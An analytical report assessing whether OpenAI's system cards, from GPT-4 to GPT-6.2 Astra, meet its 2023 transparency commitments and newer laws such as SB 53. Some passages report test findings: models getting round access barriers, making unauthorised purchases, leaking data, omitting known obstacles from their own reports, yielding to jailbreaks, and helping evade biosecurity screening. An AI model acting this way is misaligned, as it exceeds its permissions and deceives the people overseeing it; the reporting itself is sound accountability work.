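Readers can check most of this on OpenAI's website by comparing the dates of each launch announcement and its system card, and by looking through the card's contents list. OpenAI's online *Deployment safety* hub lists the recent cards. OpenAI's February 2025 progress report lists six earlier ones, covering DALL-E 3, GPT-4's image features, GPT-4o, o1, the video generator Sora and the browsing agent Operator.

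| Release | Launch | System card | Separate section on limitations or intended uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 14 March 2023 | Same day | Limitations, in the accompanying technical report |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 6 November 2023 | None | No card |
| GPT-4o | 13 May 2024 | 8 August 2024 | Neither |
| o1 | 5 December 2024 | Same day | Neither |
| Deep research | 2 February 2025 | 25 February 2025 | Neither |
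| GPT-4.5 | 27 February 2025 | Same day | Neither |
| GPT-4.1 | 14 April 2025 | None | No card |
| o3 and o4-mini | 16 April 2025 | Same day | Neither |
| ChatGPT agent | 17 July 2025 | Same day | Neither |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | Same day | Neither |
| GPT-5.2 | 11 December 2025 | Same day | Neither |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September 2026 | Same day | Neither |
| GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol | 17 November 2026 | Same day | Probably neither |

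The table leaves out smaller releases and the versions between GPT-5.2 and GPT-6. OpenAI seems to have documented those versions too, since Free Systems' *Model Cards*, a project that turns AI companies' cards into trading cards, has entries for GPT-5.3 to GPT-5.6.

The only limitations section in the table is in the GPT-4 technical report, which OpenAI published four months before it made the promise. In it, OpenAI warned that the model invented facts, could take in only a limited amount of text and knew little about events after September 2021. In September 2023, OpenAI also said in the card for GPT-4's image features that it did not consider the model fit for any medical function. That statement links a weakness to a use, as the promise requires, which the o1 card seldom did.

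OpenAI now publishes cards for a wider range of models. In July 2026 it issued the *GPT-Live System Card* (2026) for two voice models that it considered less capable than its GPT-5.5 Thinking model. In October it published the *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) for GPT-6.1 Terra, which includes results on health questions, factual errors and jailbreaks. With addenda, readers may need several documents to understand one model. For GPT-5.2, OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* referred readers to the two previous cards for most of its approach to safety.

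OpenAI also revises cards after publication. The change log in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has six entries from the first four weeks. In one, OpenAI corrected the model's health scores after finding that it had set up the tests wrongly. In another, it added a warning that finding no failures in its alignment tests did not show that the model was reliable in other settings. Both changes made the card more accurate, but people who read it only on launch day would have missed them.

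### Late and missing cards

**GPT-4o.** OpenAI released GPT-4o on 13 May 2024 and published its system card 87 days later. At launch, it said the card would cover the model's full range of inputs and outputs, and it held back the new voice features for further work. That reasonably explains a late section on voice, but not a late report on text and images, which people were already using. OpenAI said in its answers to an OECD questionnaire, published in the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, that red-teamers had access to versions of the model for several months before deployment. At least some results should have been ready in May.

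The promise probably covered GPT-4o. OpenAI called the model its new flagship and reported that it matched GPT-4 Turbo on English text and code and beat it on images, audio and other languages. The promise has no deadline, so publishing the system card late was not clearly a breach. But the promise was meant to inform users, and for almost three months GPT-4o's users had only a launch post, which included a short section on safety and limitations.

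**Deep research** is a tool that browses the web for several minutes and writes a report with sources. OpenAI launched it without a system card on 2 February 2025, for subscribers to its $200-a-month Pro plan. Shortly afterwards, OpenAI said in its progress report that it would publish one "before we expand access". It published the card on 25 February, as it opened the tool to cheaper plans.

OpenAI treated the Pro launch as a limited release. One objection is that anyone willing to pay could subscribe, which makes it public in the ordinary sense. OpenAI could also argue that deep research was a product, not a model, but it ran on a version of o3, which OpenAI had not yet released in any other form. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many disciplines, OpenAI reported 26.6% for deep research and 9.1% for o1. Part of that gap comes from deep research's ability to browse,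 but the release still seems to fall under either version of the promise.

OpenAI later took a different approach with GPT-5.6, publishing a system card before the general public could use the model. At the US government's request, OpenAI first released the model as a preview to a small group of trusted partners, and the system card was for that preview.

The deep research launch post included much of the information the assessors found missing for o1. OpenAI said the tool was for people doing intensive research in fields such as finance, science, policy and engineering. In a section on limitations, it warned that the tool could invent facts, confuse rumours with authoritative sources and fail to convey its uncertainty. OpenAI told users about the safety tests three weeks later.

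OpenAI released GPT-4.1 to developers in April 2025. A spokesperson told TechCrunch that the model would not get a separate system card because it was not a frontier model. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, responded that system cards are the AI industry's main tool for transparency about safety testing. Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project, an advocacy group, argued that the model's improved performance made a safety report more important.

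OpenAI has the better case on the wording of the promise. GPT-4.1 seems to fall outside the September 2023 version because o1 was stronger at reasoning. Whether the July version covers GPT-4.1 depends on which date is used to define the frontier. The model was well ahead of GPT-4, the frontier in July 2023, but behind the best models of April 2025.

The critics have a stronger case about what users needed. When OpenAI launched GPT-4.1, it also announced it would withdraw GPT-4.5 from its API, because the new model performed as well or better on many important tasks at a much lower cost. Developers were therefore moving from a model with a system card to one without. A month later OpenAI opened its Safety Evaluations Hub, a web page of test results that included GPT-4.1. Engadget pointed out in *OpenAI promises greater transparency on model hallucinations and harmful content* that OpenAI runs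 these tests itself and chooses which results to share. The hub only partly made up for the missing system card, because safety scores don't explain what a model is for.

GPT-4 Turbo attracted less criticism than GPT-4.1, but its missing system card is harder to excuse. OpenAI released it less than four months after making the promise and described it as more capable than GPT-4, which the July text lists as part of the frontier. OpenAI also called it the next generation of GPT-4, which weakens any argument that it was an update and not a significant new release.

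GPT-4 Turbo is therefore the most likely breach of the four. OpenAI published system cards for deep research and GPT-4o after launching them, but the commitment set no deadline. GPT-4.1 was arguably outside the commitment's scope.

### Scoring a 2026 flagship

GPT-6 Astra was OpenAI's flagship from September 2026 until GPT-6.2 Astra replaced it on 17 November. Its system card is a good test of current practice because it introduced the GPT-6 generation, and OpenAI has documented some later models as additions to it. The scores below are new, not taken from Wang and colleagues, and are based on the system card, the launch page (OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*) and the usage policies.

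In the lenient column, any specific limitation or use earns a point, and any serious risk to people or society counts as a societal risk. The strict column requires a dedicated, comprehensive account of limitations and of appropriate uses, and some discussion of fairness or bias.

| Question | Passage that decides it | Lenient | Strict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | Launch page: "state-of-the-art on computer use, browsing, software engineering", among other areas | Yes | Yes |
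| Limitations | System card: "still sometimes overreaches during engineering tasks" | Yes | No |
| Appropriate use | Launch page: "tedious tasks like filling out online forms" | Yes | No |
| Inappropriate use | GPT-Live card, on the usage policies: "These policies apply universally to OpenAI services" | Yes | Yes |
| Safety evaluations | System card: "our first model to reach the Critical level of cybersecurity capability" | Yes | Yes |
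| Societal risks | System card: improved "across Mental Health, Emotional Reliance, and Self Harm" | Yes | No |
| Adversarial testing | System card: "estimated attack success rate across 15 attempts per scenario was 8.5%" | Yes | Yes |
| **Total** | | **7 of 7** | **4 of 7** |

The three disputed points need some explanation.

The Astra card is more useful on limitations than the o1 card, partly because Astra operates software on people's behalf. A chatbot's failure on a safety test may mean little to an ordinary customer, but when Astra fails one, it has often also failed to do the job properly. OpenAI tested Astra in simulated workplaces with ambiguous instructions and confusing permissions. With the default rules on when to ask for approval, 3.0% of the tests ended in an outcome such as leaked data or an unauthorised purchase, compared with 8.0% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. For unauthorised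 transactions alone, the rate was 4.3%.

In another set of tests, Astra tried to get round a barrier, such as an access-denied message, in 19% of runs. OpenAI designed the workplace tests to be hard, and ran the barrier tests in mostly low-stakes situations without its usual outer safeguards, so the rates don't apply to everyday use. The results still give a business some idea of what could go wrong if it let Astra handle purchasing. A strict scorer would object that the information is scattered across a long section on alignment and that readers have to work out for themselves what it means for them.

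On Astra's launch page, OpenAI suggests using it to update customer records, organise a calendar, analyse scientific data and test software. The demonstrations include filling in a US tax return and formatting a legal document. These are clearly intended uses, but they show what Astra can do, not when users can rely on it without checking. Astra would still easily pass on appropriate use under the standard by which Palantir and Scale AI received points for product descriptions.

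OpenAI's reporting on societal risks may have got worse since o1. OpenAI tested o1 for social stereotypes, but the Astra card has no section on fairness and bias, though it has sections on safety, health, factual errors and alignment. OpenAI did test whether Astra refuses hateful requests that include images, but that doesn't show whether the model treats groups of people equally. By their reasoning on o1, the assessors would presumably still give Astra the point for societal risks, because OpenAI treats it as highly capable in biology and chemistry. Astra's strict score would then be 5 of 7, with the same two misses as o1.

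The newer GPT-6.2 Astra also earns all seven points on the lenient reading. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presents Astra as the model "for your hardest projects" and Sol as the one for everyday work, and reports better results on demanding tasks. The usage policies still apply. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reviewed OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) soon after its release. The passages he reproduces in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) include a Critical rating for cybersecurity, a High rating for biological and chemical risks, and an admission that resistance to jailbreaks had fallen in testing. They also include a limitation that matters to anyone who delegates a long task and reads only the final summary: both models "were more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work".

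OpenAI also warned that the new safeguards might interfere with some legitimate security testing, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol With Lower Astra API Rates* (2026). Like the medical warning from 2023, this one is for a particular group of users whose work the model may not suit.

The seven questions don't measure whether a company fixes the problems outside testers find, because a yes-or-no question about publishing red-teaming results covers only publication. *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), by the biosecurity group SecureBio, describes tests of an early version with some of its outer safeguards switched off. The model itself rarely refused requests for help with evading the screening meant to catch biological misuse. After SecureBio told OpenAI, the company supplied an updated version that refused every such request.

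### Do new laws require the same disclosures?

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires developers to publish a transparency report when they release a new or substantially modified frontier model, meaning one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The report must give the model's intended uses, any general restrictions on its use, its release date, supported languages and types of output, as well as the developer's website and a way to contact the developer. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and the role of outside evaluators. Developers can put all this in a system card. For the largest models, SB 53 therefore requires developers to report one of the two items on which OpenAI lost a point.

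OpenAI appears to have responded to SB 53 with a footnote in the GPT-Live card, where it says that the models "are intended to be used in accordance with OpenAI's Usage Policies", its service terms and its terms of use. The footnote also gives OpenAI's website, a way to contact support and a link to a list of languages. It doesn't mention SB 53, but it matches the law's list of requirements so closely that the law is very probably the reason for it. GPT-Live may be too small for the law to cover, in which case OpenAI is using the same notice more widely than it has to.

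This tells readers almost nothing about intended use. The usage policies are still mostly prohibitions, as they were when the assessors scored o1, so a reader learns only that the intended uses are roughly all those OpenAI hasn't banned. SB 53 lists intended uses and restrictions as separate items, which suggests that a list of restrictions should not satisfy both. OpenAI could reply that a general-purpose model has no narrower purpose, and that it already states in the card's introduction that GPT-Live is for natural spoken conversation. California's attorney general, who enforces the law, would have to decide whether to challenge that.

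The European Union asks developers for more information, but less of it is made public. Since August 2025, its AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models to document the tasks a model is meant to perform and the policies on acceptable use. They must also give businesses that build on the model enough information to understand its capabilities and limitations. The EU's general-purpose AI code of practice, which OpenAI has signed, includes a standard form for this documentation, with an entry for intended uses. Developers give the form to those businesses and, on request, to regulators. The code only encourages companies to consider publishing it, so OpenAI could complete every field properly without informing ordinary ChatGPT users.

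The 2023 commitments were to last only until regulations covered "substantially the same issues". Regulations so far only partly cover public reporting. SB 53 covers intended uses, restrictions and tests for catastrophic risks, but it does not require developers to publish a model's ordinary limitations or its effects on fairness and bias. The EU has rules on limitations, but they do not require publication either. It is also unclear whether a state or foreign law can end a promise made to the White House. Even if SB 53 counts, OpenAI's voluntary promise still seems to apply to limitations and to societal risks such as bias.
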